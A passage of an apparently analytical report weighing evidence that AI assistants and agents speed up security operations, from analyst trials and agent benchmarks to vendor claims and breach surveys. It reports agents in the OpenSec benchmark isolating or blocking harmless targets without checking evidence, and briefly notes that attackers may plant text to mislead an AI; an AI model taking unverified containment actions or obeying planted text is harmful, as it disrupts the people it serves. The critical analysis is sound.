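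Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how much analyst time it would take to avoid it. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 118 are malicious, and the agent again has 80% precision and recall. It clears 882 emails, about 24 of them malicious. Analysts who see the agent's verdicts would need about 26 hours to read all 882 and would catch about 13 of the 24, or one for every two hours of work. I expect many companies would have more useful work for their analysts, but a bank that has recently lost money to a phishing email might consider those hours well spent.

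The trial may also overstate how well analysts would catch an agent's mistakes. Bono built the mistakes from emails the agent had classified correctly, and these were probably easier to recognise than emails that really fool it. An email that fools the agent may fool the analyst too, whether or not the analyst sees a verdict. A real agent's explanation might also be more persuasive than a borrowed one.

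Some of the deference was also sensible. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. By the same reasoning as for containment, they should call an email malicious when the probability that it is malicious is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The Aware group knew that a cleared email had only a 5% chance of being malicious, so they needed fairly strong evidence to overrule the agent. If missing a malicious email were a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be about 1%, and the same analysts should have been much more suspicious.

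### Getting analysts to check

Psychologists call this kind of deference automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the tool did not flag. The emails that the agent wrongly cleared led to errors of omission, which are harder to notice at work because nothing draws attention to them. Over-reliance is a central concern among the SOC practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

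According to *Trusting the Tool*, showing the AI's reasons can increase over-reliance, but reduces it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the log entry behind a verdict is probably more useful than a well-written paragraph about it.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested four ways of explaining an AI's recommendations on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Participants judged alerts correctly 65% of the time with a confidence bar, 71% with a short written explanation, 78% when they could see what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence bar and an optional written explanation. Novices sometimes accepted the written explanations uncritically, yet Rajhans still recommends them as the main format for junior analysts. The study was small, and because it had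 no group without AI, it can't show whether any of the four formats was better than working without AI.

Another method is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces over-reliance. As a rough estimate from the control group's results, analysts who reviewed the 882 cleared emails without seeing the verdicts would catch about 20 of the 24 malicious ones instead of 13. But they would take 35 hours instead of 26 and wrongly flag about 300 harmless emails instead of 120. A company could do this for a random sample of cleared emails, which would add far fewer hours and false alarms and would also show how often the agent is wrong.

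### From a test to a real breach

Because these trials assigned participants at random, they provide strong evidence of cause and effect, but only for the tasks they tested. In all of them, timing started when a participant began work on evidence that somebody had already collected. None measured dwell time, because there was no period in which an intruder went unnoticed, and none measured time to contain, because nobody had to contain anything.

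The trials also had no live intruder, so the evidence did not change while the analyst read it. A real attacker may delete logs or move to another account in that time. The trials could therefore underestimate the value of speed, since the roughly 47 minutes that Dropzone's agent saved per alert may be long enough for an attacker to reach a second machine. They could also overestimate accuracy, because a real attacker may plant text to mislead the AI.

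People also behave differently in tests. A fifth of the emails in the phishing trial were malicious, and participants knew someone was scoring them. An analyst who has seen the agent clear thousands of harmless emails may stop checking, while one who is accountable for a breach may check more carefully than a freelancer working for a bonus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so the 46% could be higher or lower at work. A single session also can't show whether analysts learn to spot the agent's typical mistakes or gradually lose the skill to do so.

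Sellers ran or paid for all the large trials. Microsoft employees designed, ran and wrote up the tests of Microsoft's products, and Dropzone commissioned the test of its own. Randomisation prevents a seller from giving its product to the best analysts, but the seller can still choose tasks that suit the product and put the most flattering number in the headline. Bono's paper does this with its figure of 6.5, but it also includes the tables that show the 46%.

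Independent researchers have trouble running controlled experiments in a working SOC. Banstola and colleagues decided that such experiments were not feasible in the university SOC they studied, because they wanted to disrupt the analysts as little as possible. Microsoft's studies of customer records cover real incidents, but the customers chose whether to use the AI.

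## Benchmarks of AI agents that investigate alerts alone

Some products let an AI agent investigate an alert and decide how to respond without an analyst. Researchers test these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases with known answers. A benchmark costs much less than a trial with analysts, and researchers can repeat it whenever a new model comes out.

### How a benchmark works

To score an agent, researchers need to know exactly what the attacker did, and the victim of a real breach often doesn't know. Researchers therefore stage an attack or replay the logs of one that somebody else staged. The agent typically gets an alert and tools for searching the logs, and has to decide whether the alert indicates a real attack.

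The verdict alone is a poor measure, because an agent can be right without investigating. If most alerts about stolen passwords are real, an agent that calls all of them real will score well without opening a log. Many benchmarks therefore also score the evidence an agent finds. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) simulates eight known attacks on a fictional company and asks questions that require following a chain of clues through the logs. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer that includes the last clue before the solution earns 0.4, and earlier clues earn less. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606.

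### SIR-Bench

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent built at Amazon Web Services. The benchmark is based on 129 patterns from the company's anonymised incident records. For each pattern, software sets up a small cloud environment and attacks it from a machine in another account. If the pattern is a stolen access key, the software might use the key to enter a second account, list the stored files and copy them out. Security engineers then decide which facts a thorough investigator should find.

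A language model turned the 129 patterns into 794 cases by changing names, regions, timing and techniques. The engineers rejected about 15% of its variations. Of the 794 cases, 475 are attacks and 319 are harmless events that look suspicious, such as a business partner legitimately using a company's account.

The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14, and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, wrongly flagging 85 harmless cases. Results varied by attack type:

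| Attack type | Cases | Attacks recognised | False alarms rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force (repeated login attempts) | 194 | 99.3% | 61.0% |
| Unauthorised access | 298 | 97.3% | 76.8% |
| Misconfiguration | 175 | 94.0% | 82.7% |
| Malicious file execution | 127 | 96.3% | 47.8% |

The agent did worst at rejecting false alarms about malicious files, probably because it had only CloudTrail, Amazon's log of actions in a cloud account. CloudTrail doesn't record which programs run inside a machine. Better logs might improve the agent's handling of these alarms more than a better model would.

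The rows don't quite match the headline figure, since they imply about 100 false alarms instead of 85 and a rejection rate of 69%. The evidence figures have a more serious problem. Begimher and colleagues report that the agent made at least five discoveries beyond the alert in 68.4% of attack cases but at least three in only 64.6%, which is impossible. They also report that it found 41.9% of the expected discoveries overall, but that is the figure for its best attack type. An average across the four types would be about 34%.

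By either figure, the agent missed more than half of what the engineers thought a good investigation should find. This matters for containment because a team that learns about the stolen key but not the second account will cancel the key and leave the intruder in the second account.

### The comparison with human analysts

Begimher and colleagues write that experienced analysts typically detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. If so, the agent would be better than analysts at detecting attacks and about equal at rejecting false alarms. They attribute the human figures to "SOC operational data" but don't say which SOCs the data came from, how many analysts it covered or how the rates were measured.

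No analysts worked through the 794 cases. The human figures come from people who saw different alerts, worked under time pressure, and may have had other logs or been able to phone a colleague to ask whether they had caused the activity. Their detection rate is especially doubtful, because an attack that everyone missed doesn't appear in a SOC's records. A fair comparison would give analysts the same cases and logs, as the controlled trials did. Until someone does that, the 97.1% doesn't show that the agent is better than a person.

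### Newer and harder tests

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, an old model. The agents received 1,247 of the alerts produced by replaying four days of logs from a staged intrusion. Of these, 225 came from the attack, and every design missed at least 40% of them.

When a search found no records, the agents often took this as proof that the alert was harmless. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when they found some. Asking the model to review its own verdicts made them less accurate. In one design, the review corrected 16 verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

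Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. A second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A third makes the final decision and requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. With the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and flagged about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

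This is a big improvement, but the test is narrow. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have beaten AIDA, although nobody could have known that beforehand. AIDA caught one of the other five attack alerts. Three of those five came from network scanning and two from the attacker gaining administrator rights, which is usually much more urgent than a failed web request. AIDA did well on a second staged intrusion, catching 19 of 20 attack alerts with two false alarms.

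In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask an agent to account for a whole intrusion. They reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports on sophisticated hacking groups and hid them in 16.4 million log records. The agent starts with three leads, only one of which is real, and must cite enough records to prove each thing the attacker did. For example, if one record shows that process 4120 created a file and another shows that process 4120 was the web server, the agent must cite both to prove that the web server created the file.

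GPT-6 Astra did best of eleven models compared on ten of the 56 attacks. Of the actions provable from the logs, its searches returned sufficient evidence for 75.5%, but its reports cited that evidence for only 48.2%.

Agents have done much worse without an alert to start from. In the *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), they had to find malicious events among at least 75,000 raw log records. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of them on average. Newer models may do better, but this result is a reason not to assume that an agent good at checking alerts will also find intruders who trigger none.

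### Why most alarms would be false

About 60% of the cases in SIR-Bench are real attacks. The agent raised 546 alarms, of which 461 (84%) were correct. In a real SOC, that percentage would be far lower, because most alerts there are harmless.

Suppose only 10 of 1,000 alerts were real attacks and the agent's error rates stayed the same. The agent would recognise 97.1% of the 10 attacks, giving about 10 correct alarms. It would also wrongly flag 26.6% of the 990 harmless alerts, giving about 263 false alarms. Fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct.

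In general, if π is the share of alerts that are real, r the share of real attacks the agent recognises and f the share of harmless alerts it flags, then

share of alarms that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

| Share of alerts that are real | SIR-Bench agent (f = 26.6%) | AIDA (f = 1.2%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60%, as in SIR-Bench | 84% | 99% |
| 18%, as in the test of AIDA | 45% | 95% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 45% |
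| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.8% |

The two agents recognise almost the same share of attacks, so nearly all the difference between the columns comes from f. They were tested on different alerts, so the table doesn't show that AIDA is the better agent. The harmless cases in SIR-Bench were designed to look suspicious, while 433 of the 1,022 harmless cases in AIDA's test were successful logins to a mail server. An ordinary queue probably contains more easy alerts than SIR-Bench does, so the Amazon agent's f might be lower in practice. If 1% of alerts are real attacks, f would have to fall from 27% to about 1% for half of the agent's alarms to be right.

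The last row uses the rate given earlier for one large SOC, from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* by Yang, Chen and colleagues. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), they counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and another 27% of these came from failed attacks. If a company counted those attempts as real, 57% of the SIR-Bench agent's alarms would be right, but isolating a machine after a failed break-in would achieve little.

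### Letting the agent contain

At the benchmark's mix of cases, the probability that an alarm from the SIR-Bench agent is correct far exceeds the 4% threshold worked out earlier for isolating a laptop without asking. When 1% of alerts are real, the probability is just below that threshold. At that rate, a company that set its containment policy from the benchmark's 84% would isolate about 27 harmless machines for every infected one, if each alert concerned a different machine.

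The same agent could be more useful as a filter. Of the 1,000 alerts, it would dismiss about 727 and leave analysts 273 to read. However, it would dismiss 2.9% of real attacks, above the typical 2% target for production filters.

In alert benchmarks, agents only give a verdict. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) also lets them isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts while a simulated attacker moves from a phishing email towards data theft. Four models each played 40 episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained something harmless in 45% of its episodes, and GPT-5.2 did so in 82.5%. Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they often contained other things too. No model checked trustworthy evidence about the target before more than 54% of its containments.

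Those models are about a year old, and the instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the agents to use them. But every episode contained a real attack, and an agent that acts this readily would have many more chances to be wrong in a queue of mostly harmless alerts.

Agents also tend to propose incomplete repairs. In *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 23 models each examined copies of the disks of ten hacked machines and wrote a plan to repair them. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4% across detection and planning, and no model fully dealt with any machine. The models often proposed only the obvious first fix. They averaged only 58.8% for detecting the mechanisms an intruder leaves behind to get back in, such as a scheduled task that restarts the malware. If a company followed a plan that missed one of these mechanisms and then reconnected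 the machine, the intruder might return.

### What the tests leave out

A high score may partly reflect familiarity with the test attacks, so it may not predict how well an agent would investigate an attack that uses a method nobody has described yet. The 794 cases in SIR-Bench are variations on 129 patterns, about six per pattern, so an agent that handles one variation will probably handle the rest. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 alerts that were not in the main test but came from the same intrusion. The attacks in *ExCyTIn-Bench* and *APTInvestBench* come from incidents that security companies have written about publicly, and those reports may have been in the models' training data.

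Companies also keep different logs. *APTInvestBench* removed the network logs and found that agents' reports no longer proved 35.5% of the actions they had proved before, even though the remaining logs still contained enough evidence to prove them. Some of this drop may be ordinary variation between runs, but buyers should test an agent on their own logs before relying on a published score.

Most of these benchmarks, like the trials with analysts, have no live attacker who reacts to the investigation. The attacker in *OpenSec* continues to act, but it chooses from a short list of scripted steps. A human attacker who saw one machine go offline might speed up the theft or stop all activity for a month.

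None of the benchmarks measures how long a breach lasts in a real organisation. AIDA's 12.7 seconds and GPT-6 Astra's median of 8.2 minutes per investigation are measured from when the agent starts, and exclude any later review by an analyst. In the opening timeline, more than 62 days passed before anyone read the first alert. An agent that opened every alert immediately could remove that wait, but doing so would not change its benchmark score.

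## Records from security teams in live operation

Security operations centers already keep records that could show whether AI speeds up real investigations. Monitoring software logs when an analyst opens and closes each incident, so a vendor with many customers can compare how long incidents stay open before and after some of those customers adopt an AI tool. The records reflect normal working conditions, including the usual interruptions.

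### Microsoft's comparison of 177 organisations

Bono and colleagues were among the first to use records from security teams in live operation. For their November 2024 study, they analysed 95,522 incidents at 89 organisations that adopted Security Copilot and 88 that did not.

Organisations that buy an AI assistant may also be larger or better staffed, so a direct comparison of the two groups would be unfair. The researchers therefore used matching to select the non-adopters that most resembled the adopters beforehand. They then applied difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's speed changed rather than how fast each group was.

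Suppose adopters took 60 minutes per incident before Copilot and 45 afterwards, a fall of 25%. Over the same months, the matched organisations went from 50 minutes to 45, a fall of 10%, perhaps because Microsoft improved the console for everyone. The adopters would presumably have improved by 10% anyway, to 54 minutes, so only the 17% drop from 54 to 45 can be credited to Copilot.

A regression makes this comparison for all the incidents at once. In simplified form:

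ln(time to resolution) = a + b × adopter + c × after + d × (adopter × after) + e

"Adopter" is 1 for organisations with Copilot and 0 for the rest, and "after" is 1 for incidents after the adoption date and 0 for earlier ones. In the formula, a is the starting level, b is the gap that already existed between the groups, c is the change that both groups experienced, d is the extra change among adopters, and e is whatever else makes one incident take longer than another. Because the formula uses logarithms, the extra change d multiplies adopters' times by exp(d), which is 0.83 in the example. Bono and colleagues estimated this extra change for each of the first three months.

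| Month after adoption | Extra change in adopters' time to resolution | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3% increase | No |
| Second | 13% reduction | No |
| Third | 30% reduction | Barely (p = 0.0487) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if Copilot had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

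The third month's estimate of d is −0.359, with a standard error of 0.181. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −0.713 to −0.005. Converted back with exp(d), this range corresponds to reductions from 51% to less than 1%.

The interval is so wide because incidents at one organisation share the same staff, tools and rules. The study has 95,522 incidents but only 177 organisations, and adoption varies between organisations. Testing three months and quoting the best one also makes a false positive more likely. If Copilot had no effect and the three tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about one in seven. In the study's favour, the estimates improve month by month, as they would if analysts needed time to learn the tool.

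### What a 30% saving is worth

Before adoption, incidents took an average of 58 minutes in one group and 53 in the other. A 30% reduction is therefore about 17 minutes per incident, with a confidence interval from roughly 15 seconds to just under 30 minutes.

The study starts timing only when an analyst opens the incident, so it can't show whether alerts spent less time in the queue. SOCs have a measure for that wait, which *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) calls the mean time to pick-up. It runs from an alert's detection to the start of triage, and would have been more useful than the study's measure for judging how long a breach lasts.

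An analyst who needs 30% less time per incident can handle 43% more incidents if the time saved goes to the queue. A team that now resolves 33 of every 100 incidents, in line with the estimate that 67% go unresolved, could then resolve 47. If one of the extra 14 is a real intrusion, resolving it matters far more than saving 17 minutes. However, the study didn't measure how many incidents the adopters handled, and a team could just as well spend the time on other work.

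The study excludes incidents that took more than 12 hours, which is reasonable up to a point because analysts leave incidents open overnight without working on them. But the excluded incidents probably include many of the serious intrusions, and the cutoff can distort the comparison. If Copilot shortens an investigation from 14 hours to 10, that investigation enters the data and makes the adopters look slower. The cutoff can also make them look faster, because a case drops out if an analyst uses Copilot to investigate it further and passes the 12-hour mark. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

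Microsoft's marketing has since described the 30% result as part of "a sustained improvement that minimizes adversary dwell time". The study did not measure dwell time, and "sustained" overstates an improvement that was significant in only one of the three months.

### Which organisations choose to adopt

Bono and colleagues caution that organisations that choose to adopt Copilot may differ from others in ways the data don't show, and they describe the result as an association. In the paper on his later randomised trial, Bono still refers only to "associated improvements in live operational metrics".

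Matching removes only the differences that appear in Microsoft's records. If a new head of security buys Copilot, replaces the worst detection rules and hires two experienced analysts in the same quarter, matching can't separate Copilot's effect from the effects of the other two changes. Difference-in-differences can't either, because all three changes happen at about the same time. It assumes that adopters and non-adopters would have followed the same trend without Copilot, and nobody can observe the trend adopters would have followed without it.

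An organisation may also buy an AI assistant after an unusually bad few months, when its times would probably have recovered without it. Even if Copilot caused the whole 30% improvement, early adopters presumably expected to benefit most, so a company that buys the tool because its competitors have it may gain less.

A vendor could avoid much of this problem by offering early access to a random half of the customers on a waiting list, all of whom would have wanted the tool.

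### Four more measures

Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, looked at four other outcomes associated with adoption.

| Measure | Reduction | Complication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts per incident | 22.9% | May reflect changes to detection rules |
| Probability that an incident is reopened | 68.4% | 18.9%, and not significant, without a data filter |
| Time to classify a data-loss alert | 18.4% | Only real cases that analysts classified in the web portal |
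| Time to resolve a device policy conflict | 54.3% | IT administration, not incident response |

Of these measures, alerts per incident may come closest to measuring containment. An ongoing attack keeps setting off alerts, so a lower count could mean that analysts stopped attacks sooner. But adopters could also have lowered the count by switching off some noisy rules.

A team can improve its time to resolution by closing incidents carelessly, so reopened incidents are a rough check on quality. A 68% drop in reopened incidents would be good evidence against careless closing if it didn't depend so heavily on how the researchers filtered the data. An incident is also reopened only if someone notices the mistake. If an analyst closes a real intrusion as harmless and nobody looks again, it counts as a success on both measures.

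Data-loss software raises an alert when someone appears to be sending sensitive information where it shouldn't go. Faster classification could help stop a theft in progress, but a sample of real cases can't show how much time analysts spend on false alarms. The policy conflicts arise when two settings for the same device contradict each other, for example when one requires a firewall and another turns it off. Resolving them sooner helps zero trust, since access decisions depend on the state of the device, but it has little to do with how long a breach lasts.

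Bono and colleagues again warn that they can't identify cause and effect because of unobserved differences between organisations. Improvement on four measures is more reassuring than improvement on one, but a well-run organisation that buys Copilot would probably improve on all four even without it, so the results could still reflect which organisations adopt Copilot.

### An AI companion in a university SOC

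The fieldwork by Banstola and colleagues covers far fewer incidents but shows much more of what analysts did with the AI. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university SOC and built an agent called the Companion. It searches logs, looks up addresses and drafts a report on each ticket, but it can't change anything in the SOC's systems. The researchers opened it to experienced analysts in late April 2026 and studied the 108 tickets that six of them ran through it by the end of July.

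In the first four weeks, analysts ran only 1.4% of tickets through the Companion, because they didn't trust its written account of what other tools had found and would have had to repeat the searches themselves. After the researchers had it attach screenshots of the original results, use rose to 47.9% of tickets over the last four weeks of the records. Similarly slow uptake might also explain why Microsoft's adopters showed no gain in the first month.

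Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three heaviest users 30–50% of their time. The ticketing system doesn't record when work on an ordinary ticket begins, so they compared measured times with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the Companion | Estimated time by hand | Saving the analyst reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
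| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | Half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | 15 minutes; up to an hour if unusual | 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine; 20–30 if complex | 10 minutes per ticket |

A3's figures support the claim well. A2 may have saved half the time or almost none, depending on the tickets. If A5's tickets were routine, they may have taken more than twice as long as before, so the claim that A5 saved time depends on A5's own impression. Impressions are unreliable, and novices in Microsoft's first trial greatly overestimated how much time Copilot had saved them. However, the measured times include interruptions and the estimates don't, which makes the Companion look slower than it was. But analysts chose which tickets to give it, and may have picked the ones it handled well.

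The records are more informative about judgement. Analysts reused at least some of the Companion's text on 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. Of 40 alerts it called uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from one rule about a type of network tunnel. Such tunnels would look suspicious in many companies but are ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the Companion couldn't get that information from its tools. Nobody independently checked the final verdicts, so the study can't show how often the analyst and the Companion were both wrong.

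The time analysts save must also be worth more than the AI costs. Casoria and colleagues simulated the costs and benefits for SOCs, counting the time analysts spend checking the AI's output and redoing what it gets wrong. Most combinations of model and price lost money. With the most accurate models and little uncertainty about their performance, a SOC could justify upfront spending of about 10% of its operating costs. Letting the AI work without supervision raised that figure to 80–90%, while removing the cost of redoing mistakes raised it only to 20%. Checking therefore uses up much of the benefit, and a SOC that wants the larger saving has to give up the kind of review that the university's analysts insisted on. The simulation covers detection and analysis but not containment, so it doesn't measure the value of stopping a breach sooner.

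### Companies' claims about their own response times

Technology companies also publish figures from their own operations, usually in announcements rather than studies. To judge a claim that AI reduced the time work takes, a reader needs to know how long the work took before, how many cases were counted and of what kind, and how long it took a comparison group without the AI.

Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026) makes the boldest claim, crediting the company's SOC agents with "reducing threat mitigation time by more than 90%". The agents sort tens of thousands of unstructured threat reports a month. Google doesn't say how long mitigation took before, which events mark the start and end of the measured time, or how many of the reports described real threats.

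A week later, deSouza (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, attributed the reduction to "filtering noise and extracting intelligence instantly". Filtering alone can produce a similar reduction. Suppose a team spends an hour on each of 100 reports, five of which are real threats. An agent then dismisses the 95 harmless ones in a minute each, while the five real ones still take an hour each. The average falls from 60 minutes to just under four, a reduction of 93%, although the team deals with real threats no faster. Google's result may be much better than this, but its published figure doesn't rule out that real threats take as long as before.

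Google's claim that its triage agent does a typical 30-minute analysis in 60 seconds includes a baseline for comparison. deSouza (2026), in *Next ‘26*, adds that the agent processed over 5 million alerts in a year. Saving 29 minutes on each would amount to about 2.4 million hours, the work of some 1,200 full-time analysts. But people probably wouldn't have investigated all those alerts by hand, so the agent may be most valuable for opening alerts that would otherwise have waited or gone unread. Minutes saved per alert don't measure that benefit. deSouza also doesn't report how often the agent's verdicts were right, which matters at least as much.

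Google Cloud also reports that the bank Morgan Stanley cut its mean time to detect threats by 99.9%, from 45 minutes to 90 seconds or less. But going from 45 minutes to 90 seconds is a reduction of about 97%. A 99.9% reduction would mean detecting threats in under three seconds. The bank replaced several separate tools at the same time, so the improvement can't all be credited to AI.

| Claim | Baseline | Denominator | Comparison group |
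| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's 2024 study: 30% less time to resolution | 53–58 minutes | 95,522 incidents | 88 matched organisations |
| Google's SOC: over 90% less time to mitigate threats | Not given | Tens of thousands of reports a month | None |
| Google's triage agent: 30 minutes cut to one | A "typical" manual analysis | Over 5 million alerts | None |
| Morgan Stanley: 45 minutes cut to 90 seconds | 45 minutes | Not given with the claim | Only its own earlier time |

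Foresite's *Autonomy without losing accountability* (2026) reports that mean time to investigate fell by about 60% in the security company's live operations. The research firm Omdia reviewed the data, which may add some credibility. Much like Microsoft's measure, time to investigate covers only the time from opening an alert to reaching a conclusion.

Even when a report states how many cases were tested, its accuracy figure may not be useful. According to Anthropic's *eSentire scales elite cybersecurity expertise with Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, the security company eSentire found that its AI matched top analysts with 95% accuracy across 1,000 investigations. If fewer than 5% of those investigations involved real attacks, a program that labeled every case harmless would have scored at least as well. To judge the result, a buyer would need to know how many of the investigations involved real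 attacks and how often the AI and the analysts agreed on those.

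## Breach surveys and incident-response casework

Records of individual alerts can't show how long a whole breach lasts, but IBM and Mandiant both publish yearly reports that try to measure this. IBM surveys organisations that have had a breach, while Mandiant, a Google business that investigates intrusions for clients, uses its own cases. Their latest figures appear to conflict. The organisations IBM surveyed took an average of 183 days to discover a breach, while in half of Mandiant's cases the intruder was noticed within 14 days.

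### IBM's survey

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports on the latest edition of the survey, which covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. They took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, up from 241 a year earlier. The time to identify a breach rose from 181 to 183 days, and the time to contain it rose from 60 to 64.

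As Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, writes, organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation in security were 65 days faster than those that used none, and their breaches cost $1.93 million less. In the 2025 edition, the gap was 80 days and $1.9 million. IBM broke that year's times down by level of use:

| Use of AI and automation | Share of organisations | Days to identify | Days to contain | Total |
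| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extensive | 32% | 153 | 51 | 204 |
| Limited | 40% | 183 | 60 | 243 |
| None | 28% | 212 | 72 | 284 |

The 2025 report doesn't define "extensive" precisely. It associates the term with using the tools throughout prevention, detection, investigation and response, but sets no minimum number of tools or share of alerts, so organisations seem to have classified themselves. The 2026 study apparently kept the same levels, since IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026) refers to Indian organisations with "limited or no use". "AI and automation" is also a broad term that covers both simple scripts and AI agents, so a buyer can't use the gap to choose between them.

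The Ponemon Institute, which conducts the survey for IBM, recruits the organisations and interviews people there who know about the breach. It interviewed 3,470 people for the 2025 edition. Each year it recruits a new sample with a similar mix of industries, sizes and locations. IBM acknowledges that the sampling is not scientific and that Ponemon did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. IBM also believes that the sample leans towards organisations with mature privacy or security programmes. The study leaves out very small and very large breaches, and in 2025 it covered only those that compromised between 2,960 and 113,620 records.

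### From the gap to a cause

IBM's wording varies between correlation and causation. In its 2025 report, IBM calls the link between AI and lower costs a "correlation", but also says that organisations "drove down" the length of their breaches by using AI. In 2026, it describes AI and automation as "delivering an average savings of USD 1.93 million per breach".

The gap could arise even if AI had no effect on response times. Suppose well-staffed organisations deal with a breach in 200 days on average and badly staffed ones in 300, whether or not they use AI. If 80% of the extensive users of AI are well staffed but only 20% of the non-users are, the two groups would average 220 and 280 days. That is a gap of 60 days, almost as large as the one IBM found in 2026.

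Staffing also seems to affect the cost of a breach. In IBM's 2025 report, breaches cost an average of $5.22 million at organisations with a serious shortage of security skills and $3.65 million at those with little or no shortage. The $1.57 million difference is not far below the difference between extensive users of AI and non-users. The report compares simple averages, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from that of staffing. To do that, IBM would have to compare AI users with non-users that have similar staff and budgets.

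The same report contains something close to a placebo test. It lists 21 factors associated with lower breach costs, each considered separately. One is "quantum security tools", which protect data against future quantum computers that could break today's encryption. As far as anyone knows, no thief had such a computer in 2024 or 2025. Yet these tools were associated with a cost reduction of $196,951, almost the same as the $201,201 for software that runs automated response playbooks, and more than the reduction for employee training. Quantum security tools may have helped a little, because companies must find their sensitive data before installing them, but it is more likely that companies that prepare for quantum computers are also careful about everything else.

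The reductions for all 21 factors total about $3.8 million, or 85% of the average cost of a breach that year, though IBM doesn't claim that they can be added together. Almost every good practice on the list appears to save between $110,000 and $230,000, probably because the same well-run organisations have most of them in place.

Shorter breaches can hardly account for the whole $1.93 million saving. According to SecureWorld, breaches that lasted less than 200 days cost an average of $4.32 million in 2026, and longer ones cost $5.65 million, a difference of $1.33 million. The other $600,000 or more could come from AI limiting the damage in ways unrelated to time, or from differences between the organisations.

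The dates are also uncertain, because someone has to work out afterwards when a breach began. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs. IBM's average time to identify a breach is twice that, so many of these organisations had probably deleted the logs from the first day of the breach before they discovered it. Some respondents must have relied on other evidence or guessed. An organisation may also have bought its AI tools after the breach, perhaps because of it, and still described itself as an extensive user when Ponemon surveyed it.

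### Reasons to believe in a real effect

Breach times fall steadily as use increases. In 2025, limited users were about 40 days faster than non-users, and extensive users were about 40 days faster than limited users. A similar gap appeared in 2026 among a new set of organisations, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in one sample. Confounding would produce the same pattern, though, because good staff could also shorten breaches every year.

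Randomised trials provide better support, because they show that AI can make analysts faster at some tasks, but the time saved is far smaller. Analysts with Dropzone's agent saved about 47 minutes per alert, and it would take about 2,000 such savings in sequence to add up to 65 days. In IBM's 2025 figures, 59 of the 80 days in the gap came before anyone discovered the breach. If AI caused the gap, it must have worked mainly by detecting intruders who would otherwise have gone unnoticed, or by getting someone to open an alert that would have waited for weeks, and the trials tested neither effect.

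Some biases could also hide part of the benefit. Organisations with poor monitoring may never discover their longest breaches, so surveys miss them. Organisations with good monitoring can trace an intruder further back, which makes their breaches look longer. AI may stop the easy attacks before they become breaches, so its users have only the difficult ones to report.

AI and automation therefore quite likely shorten breaches somewhat, but the survey can't show by how much. A company that buys an AI tool without hiring anyone to act on its alerts should not expect to save 65 days.

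### Mandiant's cases

The full edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigation into targeted attacks that the company identified in 2025. Its investigators look for the earliest evidence of the intruder in logs and on disks, which is generally more reliable than what managers remember. The median dwell time rose from 11 to 14 days.

| Who revealed the intrusion | Share of cases, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2024 | Median dwell time, 2025 |
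| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The organisation itself | 52% | 10 days | 9 days |
| An outsider, such as the police | 34% | 11 days | 25 days |
| The attacker, typically in a ransom note | 14% | 5 days | 7 days |
| Anyone | 100% | 11 days | 14 days |

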